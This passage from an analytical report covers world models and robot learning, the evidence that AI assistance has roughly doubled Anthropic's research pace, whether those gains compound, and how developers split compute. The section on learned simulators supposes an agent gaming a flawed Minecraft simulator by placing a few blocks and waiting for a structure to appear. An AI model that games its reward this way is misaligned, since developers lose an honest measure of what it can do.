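The researchers tested this in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. In one of them, they compared it with Octo, which learned to imitate more than a million robot recordings, and with Cosmos. They had adapted both to the same type of arm. Each success rate comes from ten trials:

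| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 50% | 10% | 0% |

Eight successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Meta also ran the comparison itself, and evaluated only 80 actions per round with Cosmos because generating video is slow. Choosing each action still took four minutes with Cosmos, compared with 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2.

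The results are good evidence that 62 hours of robot data can be enough for simple tasks when a model has already learned from a million hours of other video. They are much weaker evidence of general physical skill, because the researchers tried several camera positions until one worked well and gave the robot pictures of the intermediate steps for the pick-and-place tasks. Without these pictures, the robot would have to plan further ahead, and small errors in its predictions would accumulate.

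### Training agents inside a learned world

Dreamer 4 goes further by training an agent inside its world model. Hafner and colleagues tested it on getting a diamond in the video game Minecraft, which requires gathering wood, making a series of tools and digging. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent learned only from 2,541 hours of recorded play, without playing the real game during training.

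The world model first learned to predict each frame from the earlier frames and the player's actions. The same network then learned to imitate the players and predict rewards for 20 tasks. After that, the agent practised inside the world model. It started from a recorded moment and chose an action, the world model generated the result, and the reward model scored it. RL then raised the probability of actions that did better than expected.

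This training gives little weight to distant rewards. Each extra frame of delay reduces a reward's value by 0.3%, so at 20 frames a second, a reward one minute away has 2.7% of its full value. A diamond 20 minutes away would have almost no effect on the first action. During the test, the agent therefore followed a fixed sequence of prompts that took it through easier goals.

In 1,000 games of one hour each, the agent made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. It was the first agent to find diamonds without any practice in the real game. An agent based on Google's Gemma 3, a model pretrained on text and images, made the pickaxe in 11% of games. An older OpenAI agent that imitated 270,000 hours of YouTube gameplay rarely got past making sticks.

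Few of the recordings needed labels, which is the most important result for web video. With the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the world model got 85% or 100% of the benefit of having them all, depending on the measure of picture accuracy. With labels from only one of the game's three dimensions, it got about 80% of the benefit in the other two. If this carries over to the real world, a small amount of labelled robot data could make a large store of ordinary video useful.

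That is a big step from Minecraft, a single game with fixed rules. Dreamer 4's world model also stays consistent for only 9.6 seconds. Genie 3 can produce much more varied scenes, but according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, agents can stay in them for only a few minutes and do little more than walk and jump.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview whose later editions cover Dreamer 4, compares this recipe to language model training, which also starts with a large body of human data and continues with RL. But unlike a coding environment, which runs the actual program, a learned simulator can be wrong about the consequences of an action. In Oasis, an earlier learned imitation of Minecraft, placing a few blocks often made a large structure appear from nowhere. An agent rewarded for building a wall there could learn to place a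 few blocks and wait for the rest to appear. Learned simulators are therefore most promising where no exact simulator is available, such as for a robot handling cables. They offer little for programming, where running the code takes little compute and gives exact results.

### World Labs and simulated practice

World Labs, a company co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, is trying to make generated worlds accurate enough for robots. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduced the company's latest model, also called Atlas, on 1 September. World Labs trained the model on text, images, video and 3D data, and it takes exact camera positions as input. It can usually reconstruct a scene, including the distance to each point, from two or three photographs, and it generates plausible content for the parts that no photograph shows. World Labs released it to developers on 12 November.

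World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (July 2026) reports that robots trained entirely in simulation could pack boxes and do other complex tasks on real hardware. Huxiu's *李飞飞World Labs发布Atlas* (2026), a Chinese report, adds that the tasks included winding cable and moving test tubes, and that the robots worked for an hour without a break. The simulations came from SceniX, a robotics company that World Labs had just acquired. These results predate the release of Atlas, so they don't show that Atlas is a good simulator.

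World Labs required only that the simulator rank robot policies in the right order, not that success rates in simulation match those in reality. Suppose three policies succeed 90%, 70% and 50% of the time in simulation but 75%, 60% and 40% in reality. The simulator overstates all three success rates, but a developer who relied on it would still choose the best policy.

World Labs argues against relying on web video for robotics because video doesn't systematically cover objects' physical properties or the ways robots fail. It also claims that Atlas gets better with more training compute. World Labs has a commercial interest in both claims, and the second also suits its new owner, the chip company AMD. AMD bought World Labs for $8.2 billion, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026).

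### Does robot learning follow a scaling law?

The boldest claims about robotics data come from Generalist, which sells robot models. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, reports that the error after training on a particular task follows

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where L is the error in predicting the next movement, D is the number of recorded action sequences in pretraining, and D_c and α are constants for that task. To illustrate, if α were 0.1, ten times as much data would reduce the error by 21%, and halving it would take about 1,000 times as much. Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more data, while models with 6 or 7 billion continued to improve.

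As with pretraining loss, a lower prediction error doesn't show how many new tasks a robot can do. Generalist also ran tests on real robots, and more pretraining data led to higher success rates. University researchers Ai, Dai and colleagues found a different kind of scaling when they trained a single controller on about 1,000 simulated robot bodies, including ones with two, four and six legs. It could then control real robots without further training.

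GEN-0 learned from 270,000 hours of people's manual work, and its successor GEN-1, released in April 2026, from more than 500,000. Almost none of this is data that robots gathered. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes the "data hands" behind it, wearable pincers that record a person's movements and surroundings. Generalist says that GEN-1 then needed about one hour of robot data per task to reach these success rates:

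| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The gap between the first two columns is good evidence that pretraining on human movements helps, because the untrained version had the same design as GEN-0. The further rise to 99% is harder to attribute because GEN-1 had about twice as much data, but also more compute, RL and new techniques for running the model. Generalist chose these tasks and acknowledges that others didn't reach 99%. Even with a 99% success rate, a robot that handles 1,000 items a day would fail on about ten of them.

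Generalist says that robotics is "no longer limited by data", but its dataset is still small by the standards of language models. By V-JEPA 2's method of counting, its 500,000 hours amount to about 0.9 trillion tokens, compared with the 15.5 trillion used to train Kimi K2. The dataset is also small compared with those used for video models. At the 10,000 hours a week it reported in November 2025, Generalist would need more than 37 years to collect as many hours as Cosmos was trained on. However, an hour of recorded hand movements is surely more useful for training a robot than an hour of ordinary video.

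Robots can also learn from their own practice. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence, another company that develops robot models, described π*0.6, a model that learns from its own attempts and from people who take over by remote control when it makes a mistake. A separate network estimates whether each action made success more likely, and training favours the actions that did. The company reported that this more than doubled how many times per hour robots completed some of the hardest tasks, and roughly halved failures.

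Such practice is slow because a robot can make only one attempt at a time, whereas a developer can run 64 attempts at a coding task at once. Generalist estimates that π*0.6 takes about 34 seconds to fold a box, so one robot would need about 36 minutes for 64 attempts, plus the time to reset the boxes. Thousands of robots in paid work could collect experience much faster, but they first have to be useful enough for customers to buy them.

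### Does physical training improve other skills?

None of these experiments shows that video or robot data makes a model better at mathematics, programming or research. Generalist measures performance on physical tasks, and the Veo experiments measure it on visual tasks. V-JEPA 2, combined with a language model, did better than other models of about 8 billion parameters on several tests, but the questions were about videos.

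The Minecraft results suggest that each kind of data helps most with tasks close to it. Starting from Gemma 3 worked much better than training from scratch, so knowledge from text and images transfers to controlling a player. But starting from the world model worked better still, even though Gemma 3 had been trained with much more data and compute. Text evidently doesn't teach a model everything it needs to act in a visual world. The results don't show whether learning to act in that world improves a model's work with text.

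A developer could test whether learning from video transfers to text tasks by training two language models with equal compute, one on text alone and the other on text and video, then giving both the same RL. The second would have trained on less text, so any advantage on written mathematics, coding and research tasks would be strong evidence of transfer. If it did better only on tasks with pictures, video would be useful for those tasks but not a source of general progress.

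Better visual skill would still be valuable, for example in the animation and 3D-modelling projects of the Remote Labor Index. Robots could also help research without transfer of skill, by running experiments whose results nobody has written down yet. The speed of the experiments would probably limit this.

### Yann LeCun's case against scaling language models

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist and one of the researchers behind V-JEPA 2, advocates learning from the physical world. Before leaving Meta, he argued that making language models bigger would not be enough to reach human-level AI, according to the publication Transformer. His new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build world models that predict the effects of actions.

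In LeCun's alternative, as Transformer describes it, one system would learn abstract representations by observing the world, and a second would act and learn from the consequences. An agent could then compare possible plans before trying any of them. Supporters suspect that a better model of cause and effect would also help with office work that takes many steps, such as launching a product in a new market, where language models are often unreliable.

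Physical data appeals partly because people learn from so little experience. The magazine's writer passed a driving test after about 50 supervised hours, whereas language models have read countless books about driving and can't drive. But Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles and still make strange mistakes. At 25 miles an hour, that distance takes 8 million hours, 160,000 times as long as the writer needed. Physical experience alone evidently doesn't make a system learn as efficiently as a person, so LeCun's case depends more on his proposed way of learning than on the data.

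Language models may also form their own world models. Researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found a representation of the board inside it, although it had never seen the board or the rules. But in another experiment, a model that gave almost perfect driving directions for New York City had an internal map full of impossible routes.

The main reply to LeCun is that language models keep improving without the changes he proposes, as in their recent steep rise on the Remote Labor Index. Leading models accept images as well as text, but none of the developers' explanations for their recent gains relies on robot data or a separate world model. This makes it unlikely that a lack of physical experience was what limited progress in computer-based work up to 2026. LeCun's claim is about human-level AI, however, and the models could still stall before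 reaching it.

World models are also at an earlier stage. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, calls today's general-purpose ones "sort of GPT-2 equivalents" in Transformer's article. To improve as much as GPT-3 did over GPT-2, they will need much more data, preferably first-person video of everyday tasks. Startups already pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that AGI still requires one or two big ideas. LeCun's approach would look like one of those ideas if a system built on it planned long tasks outside the physical world better than a language model trained with the same compute.

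## How much of current progress comes from AI doing AI research?

If AGI still requires one or two big ideas, AI systems may help find them. They already do much of the everyday work of AI research, such as writing code and running experiments. In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI's help was probably the main reason. Outsiders can check only part of that conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

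### How AI speeds up research

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model learns better when mathematics comes late in pretraining. Writing the code takes two days, running the tests takes another two, and interpreting the results takes one. If an AI system writes the code in an hour, the project takes just over three days instead of five, about 1.6 times as fast. The researcher could also have the AI system write ten variants and test them all at once, which would produce ten times as many results but use ten times as much compute.

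An AI system can also start the runs, fix them when they crash, and choose which of the ten variants should get the compute. In some cases it can search for a better algorithm on its own. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, was an early example. A language model proposed changes to a program, an automatic test scored each version, and the best versions became starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve made one program used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. That program therefore probably took up about a twentieth of the training time.

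AI now does far more of the coding. According to Anthropic's own figures, reported by Tom's Hardware, Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges, and a typical engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2021 to 2025. In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast the following April. As with AlphaEvolve, a gain on one piece of code presumably speeds up a whole training run by much less.

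Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to estimate the true gain. If each line of code is as good as those written before 2025, all the models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.

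### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR carried it out. METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

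The main public measurement is AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it covers only the error in each model's score. Other reasonable choices, such as a different assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes differences between its best models harder to measure.

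When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says the difference could be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, raises the opposite possibility, that Anthropic optimises more heavily for its internal benchmarks.

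Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He adds that, with them included, one can no longer argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace, as one could with public models alone. METR saw the unreleased models' scores but did not ask to try the models themselves.

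Most of the METR team judged that the overall pace had roughly doubled, but would not have been surprised by a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times. This judgement also relied on internal measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks that METR could not publish. Anthropic said it redacted information that could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible reason, but readers who can't see the evidence have little basis for preferring an estimate of 2 times to one of 1.5.

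Anthropic's estimate was similar. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

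### Did AI cause the acceleration?

METR's best guess, which is a subjective judgement, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks that factors other than AI played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

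Anthropic's speed-up may have come from reasoning training that it was late to scale up, as nostalgebraist suspects. OpenAI had a similar speed-up in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to help much with research. Each company's rate of improvement has doubled only once. If AI assistance had added a second doubling to the one from reasoning training, the leading models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024.

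This objection is serious because it explains both the size and the timing of Anthropic's acceleration without AI playing a role. It is partly compatible with METR's account, since a late RL scale-up could be one of the factors in late 2025. The disagreement is about why the faster pace lasted. METR thinks AI kept it going, but Cotra, who works at METR and did not see the unredacted report, notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons. The 80% figure is hard to defend against nostalgebraist's explanation using only the public evidence.

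A jump in model size is a weaker alternative explanation. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos Preview may have used more compute than Anthropic's trend would predict. If so, the pace of progress should have fallen back afterwards. The unreleased models make a temporary jump less likely, and METR's finding about training compute is also evidence against it.

### From faster models to faster researchers

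Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Researchers mainly improve algorithmic efficiency, which is only one of the two factors in effective compute, so the first step is to calculate how much faster efficiency must grow. In the earlier growth-accounting example, compute contributed 1.39 a year on a log scale and efficiency 1.79, for a total of 3.18. If the total doubles to 6.36 and compute still contributes 1.39, efficiency has to contribute 4.97, which is 2.8 times its old rate. Cotra gives a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

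The second step asks how much more labour it takes to find improvements 2 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so a common model is

S = L^0.55 × C^0.45

The speed of algorithmic progress can be modelled as S = L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour from people and AI together, C is the compute for experiments, and all three are relative to their earlier levels. Ten times as much labour makes progress about 3.5 times as fast. Four times as much compute alone makes it 1.87 times as fast, and the two together make it about 6.6 times as fast.

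Cotra uses a simpler version in which labour and compute count equally, so S is proportional to the square root of labour. Making progress 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times the labour, compared with 3.5 to 7.4 times under the exponents above.

Cotra then corrects for ideas becoming harder to find. A company that makes two years of progress in one also uses up two years' worth of the easier ideas. Hiring and growth in compute used to make up for the rising difficulty, but the number of people is growing no faster than before, so AI has to make up the rest. Cotra estimates that after several months at the faster pace, the gain needed from AI is perhaps 10-fold, with wide uncertainty. This is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in informal Slack polls.

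"Ten times the labour" here means employees who do everything ten times as fast, including thinking and talking, rather than ten times as many employees, who would have to coordinate and would get in each other's way. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a gain of 4 means that Anthropic would be just as well off without any AI assistance if its technical staff could work at four times their normal speed. According to the essay, it is very unlikely that Anthropic's systems had reached even that level.

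The main weakness of Cotra's calculation is that the result depends heavily on METR's uncertain estimate. METR considers speed-ups of both 1.3 and 3 in overall progress plausible, but with the growth rates above and equal weights, the first would require a little over twice the labour and the second about 21 times as much. The Slack polls don't resolve this uncertainty, because people are poor judges of their own productivity.

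### How much of the credit belongs to research compute?

Cotra's calculation also assumes that research compute grew no faster than before. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had a strong reason to add compute faster. In the model, the benefit of an extra unit of research compute is proportional to (L/C)^0.55, where L is research labour and C is research compute. If AI multiplies labour by ten, that benefit rises 3.5-fold, because researchers have many more ideas to test. If the price of compute stays the same, the company should keep buying until compute has also risen tenfold.

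Labour and compute then rise by the same factor, so their shares of the gain on a log scale equal their exponents, 55% and 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that under this split, 44 percentage points of the 80% that METR credits to AI belong to AI and 36 to research compute. The remaining 20% has other causes. METR's ruling on training compute is consistent with this because compute for experiments is a separate quantity.

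Tadepalli's version also requires a much smaller gain in labour. If compute grows as fast as labour, progress rises in proportion to both, so progress 2 to 3 times as fast needs only 2 to 3 times the labour. Most outside estimates of AI's effect on productivity are much closer to that than to Cotra's figure of 10 times.

The assumption that each extra unit of compute costs the same is doubtful, because Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them away from training and paying customers. Tadepalli calculates that rising costs would bring AI's share to 80% only if the cost of another unit of research compute rose about 2.5-fold each time the amount doubled. The share could also reach 80% if Anthropic had been slow to react, but it would have had to make less than a third of the best adjustment, for example by only doubling research compute after a tenfold gain in labour. Tadepalli would be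 "shocked" by that, because how to divide up compute is one of the most important decisions at any leading AI company.

The timing is also a problem, because only compute growth beyond the earlier trend can explain an acceleration. Josh You found that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2023. If research compute had been growing at the same rate, it would have had to grow tenfold in one year to get ahead of its trend by a factor of 2.5. With total spending still growing fourfold, research's share of Anthropic's compute would have become 2.5 times as large. That could have happened, but METR has published no figure for it.

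The two accounts also differ in how they assign causes. If Anthropic added compute because AI had produced so many ideas to test, then neither the ideas nor the compute would have achieved much alone. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the whole effect for this reason. That is reasonable for estimating what would happen without AI assistance. Tadepalli's split is more useful to a government considering a limit on research compute, because it implies that the limit would slow progress considerably even if AI systems kept getting better.

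### How good are the models at research?

Most direct evidence about productivity comes from surveys. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), participants estimated that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 and their speed by 3. They put the multiplier for value at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected it to reach 2.5 in March 2027. Speed presumably rose more than value because AI makes some low-value work quick enough to be worth doing.

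A METR experiment from early 2025 shows why such answers need checking. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24%. It made them 19% slower, but afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are now out of date, so the slowdown is not evidence about the models of late 2026, but people may still misjudge how much AI helps them. METR (2026) made a similar criticism of Anthropic's February risk report, which relied on a small staff survey to argue that Anthropic's models could not automate research. METR added that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating all of it.

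TasteVal, a test that Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, measures how well a model chooses experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model designed experiments and drew conclusions, and the same coding agent ran the experiments in every case. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies the best model then was about a quarter to a third as efficient as the best human attempt.

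This matters because a shortage of compute is the usual reason for thinking that more AI labour won't help much. Using compute 2.3 times as efficiently is equivalent to having 2.3 times as much, which would raise progress by about 45% in the model above. However, Anthropic's researchers may choose experiments better than the recruited experts, and eight tasks that fit into a test are probably easier to define than the questions a company most needs to answer.

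Epoch AI tested six models on real work in November. Hong reported that none met its standard for employees and that, on research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's capability index, so a high index score is an unreliable guide to research ability.

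The results of the two tests can both be correct. TasteVal gives a model a defined task and measures how efficiently it reaches an answer, whereas Epoch AI's researchers also had to judge whether an analysis was original and had found the important points. This difference fits METR's finding at Anthropic that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described early signs that it soon might. People still do much of the work of deciding what matters, and AI helps them test their decisions much faster.

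### Will the gains compound?

Better models could speed up the research that produces still better models. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes the opposing view that AI will speed up progress, but harder problems or a lack of compute will keep that progress from becoming explosive.

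A simple model shows what they disagree about. Suppose research compute is fixed, AI does all the research, and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency also doubles the amount of AI labour, because the same chips can run twice as many copies. Doubling the labour then multiplies the pace of research by 2^0.55, or 1.46. If each doubling of efficiency takes 1.2 times as much research as the last, then starting from four months, the doublings would take 4, 3.3, 2.7 months and so on, and any number of them would fit within about 22 months. If each takes 1.8 times as much research, the intervals lengthen instead, to 4.9 months and then 6.0.

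The threshold is therefore a 1.46-fold increase in difficulty per doubling. If research compute doubled along with labour each time, the threshold would rise to twofold, making compounding easier to sustain. Nobody has measured the actual increase well. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that relaxing some statistical assumptions can change existing estimates of software progress by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that better data, rather than new algorithms, may account for most of the gain. If so, the difficulty of future gains may depend on how much it costs to produce good training tasks and text with AI.

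As long as people do part of the work, they limit the speed of the whole project. If AI does 90% of a project almost instantly and people still need the same time for the other 10%, the project can become at most ten times as fast. Raising the automated part from 90% to 99% would allow another tenfold gain. So a long period of modest speed-ups is weak evidence that full automation would also bring only a modest one.

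Another problem is that some improvements are hard to notice in small experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a way of reducing the memory a language model needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and mainly tested it on small models, where memory wasn't a constraint, so its value became clear only as models grew. AI systems that can run thousands of small experiments might miss discoveries like this, and a developer can run only a few large ones.

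Training time limits how much faster research can speed up AI progress. Suppose a new model takes two months of research, three months of training and one month of testing. Making the research ten times as fast shortens the cycle only from 6 months to 4.2. A company can use more efficient algorithms to shorten the training run, but it then gives up the more capable model it could have trained in the full three months. But developers can improve an existing model with further RL instead of starting again, so the limit is probably less strict than it was when progress depended on rare, very large pretraining runs.

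Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details here too. Tadepalli thinks experiment compute isn't a bottleneck because Anthropic can keep adding more, which would make further acceleration depend on the company's budget.

The capability scores don't yet show compounding. Compounding should make the curve keep getting steeper, but nostalgebraist describes Anthropic's public scores as two roughly straight lines with a sudden change of slope between them. The data are noisy and cover only about a year since the change. Cotra's argument about harder ideas also allows for a straight line, even while AI assistance improves quickly, because the extra help may so far have only offset the growing difficulty.

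### A driver or a multiplier?

The estimates above suggest that AI accounts for roughly 13% to 40% of Anthropic's current progress. If progress is twice as fast as before, half of it is additional, and if AI accounts for 80% of that half, it accounts for 40% of the total. With the lower speed-up of 1.4, about 29% of progress is additional, and Tadepalli's share of 44% brings AI's contribution to 13% of the total.

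| Speed-up in overall progress | If AI caused 80% of the speed-up | If AI caused 44% of the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 40% of current progress | 22% |
| 1.4 times | 23% | 13% |

These figures are slightly too low because they assume AI contributed nothing to the old pace of progress. But if nostalgebraist is right about late RL scaling, AI's share could be smaller than any figure in the table. Anthropic may also benefit more from AI than other developers do. METR has published no comparable study of OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

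Even a 22% share would be large enough to call AI research labour a driver. But AI systems raise a model's scores indirectly, by finding a better pretraining recipe, building RL environments, rewriting training text or fixing a training run, and each of those gains also counts towards pretraining, RL or data. For example, if AI helped find the improvements behind the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026, that gain belongs to both pretraining and AI research, so adding the two shares would count it twice.

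AI research labour is therefore best understood as multiplying the returns to the other methods, as human researchers have always done. Its growth can account for much of an acceleration, but it can't get more progress from a method that has nothing left to discover. Its main advantage is that a company could redirect it within days from a method with falling returns to a more promising one, whereas robot data does little for mathematics. The more research AI does, the less likely it is that the exhaustion of any single method would stop progress for long.

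## What does the division of computing power reveal?

A developer can move its chips, like its AI researchers, from one method to another. Chips are expensive, so how a company divides them should show which methods it expects to work. However, people who try to infer developers' beliefs from compute figures often confuse two different divisions of computing power.

The model split is how compute is divided within one model's training, for example between pretraining and RL. The fleet split is how a company divides all the chips it owns or rents among experiments, final training runs (those that produce a released model), serving customers and other uses. Either split can change without the other. If final runs take 10% of a company's research compute, raising RL's share of those runs from 20% to 50% shifts only 3% of its research compute.

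Under a simple model, a developer's split of compute between pretraining and RL would reveal what it believes about their relative returns. Suppose capability depends on a × ln P + b × ln R, where P is pretraining compute and R is RL compute. For a fixed total, the best split gives RL a share of b / (a + b). A developer that gives RL a quarter of the compute is then acting as if a 1% increase in pretraining compute would raise capability three times as much as a 1% increase in RL compute.

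Developers don't choose this division freely, though. They may give RL less computing power than they would like because they lack good tasks or have to release a model soon. The best share for RL can also rise with total computing power even when the method stays the same, as it did in the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues.

### RL's share of a model's training

Few developers publish the model split. For DeepSeek-R1 and its sister model R1-Zero, figures for RL ranged from under 4% to about 20% of pretraining compute. xAI said in July 2025 that it had run RL for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining. DeepSeek's technical report on V3.2 gives a budget for post-training, which is mostly RL, of more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. Kourabi and Patel add estimates for two other developers:

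| Model | Date | RL or post-training, relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | First half of 2025 | Probably under 5% | Estimate by Kourabi and Patel |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 100% | Disclosed by xAI |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Over 10% | Disclosed by DeepSeek |
| Qwen models | January 2026 | About 5% | Estimate by Kourabi and Patel |

These figures don't form a trend. Grok 4's ratio was at least 20 times that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet Gemini was one of the strongest models of its time, so a high ratio doesn't measure success. Kourabi and Patel believe Google used more RL for Gemini 3, but still little compared with other leading developers. All four figures predate the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026, so they can't show whether developers have since moved compute back to pretraining.

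The ratio also depends on whether it compares cost or operations. RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining because much of it is generating text one token at a time. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's maximum speed. For RL, it gives 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. If pretraining runs at 25% and RL at 10%, the same number of operations takes 2.5 times as many chip-hours in RL. An RL stage that costs 10% as much as pretraining would then perform only 4% as many operations. DeepSeek's figure for V3.2 is a share of cost, while Epoch AI's 20% for R1 is a share of operations, so the two figures don't show that DeepSeek cut back on RL.

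Developers can also reuse a base model. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute to pretrain a base model, then trains three successive models from it with 10, 30 and 60 units of RL. Each model's ratio of RL to pretraining compute is 60% or less, but the company has used as much compute for RL in total as for pretraining. If it then pretrains a new base with 300 units and uses 90 for RL, the ratio falls from 60% to 30% even though RL compute has grown by half.

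### How companies divide their fleets

The best public baseline for a whole company is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. By that estimate, OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute, with $1.8 billion going to inference and $5 billion to research and development (R&D). The figures come from documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. They presumably exclude what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

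Part of the R&D total rests on an assumption. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took this to mean two years and counted $2 billion in research costs for 2024.

OpenAI's final training runs cost only about $500 million, or 10% of its R&D spending. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the largest run, GPT-4.5, from the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000), the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the price of a chip-hour ($1.50 to $3). Middle values of about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 give $390 million, which is most of the total. The other $4.5 billion went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

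Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that published their R&D compute spending when they went public. MiniMax spent 22.6% of its $141 million on final runs, and Z.ai spent 12.3% of its $216 million. Companies behind the frontier can copy what already works, so they should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction better than Z.ai, but its share drops to about 12% when the final runs for its video models are excluded. That figure is a lower bound because the total still includes the research behind those models.

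Final runs seem to be a small part of Anthropic's spending too. Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That many operations would take about 112 million chip-hours on chips running at 25% of a maximum speed of about 10^15 operations a second. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs $225 million, or 2.3% of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. A run consisting mostly of RL would cost more, but still only about $560 million at 10% of maximum speed.

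These companies probably spend so much of their computing power on experiments partly because they expect more from finding better methods than from larger final runs. But many experiments prepare for the next big run, and others test RL recipes or ways to filter text. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the $4.5 billion went to improving pretraining.

### When a falling share hides growth

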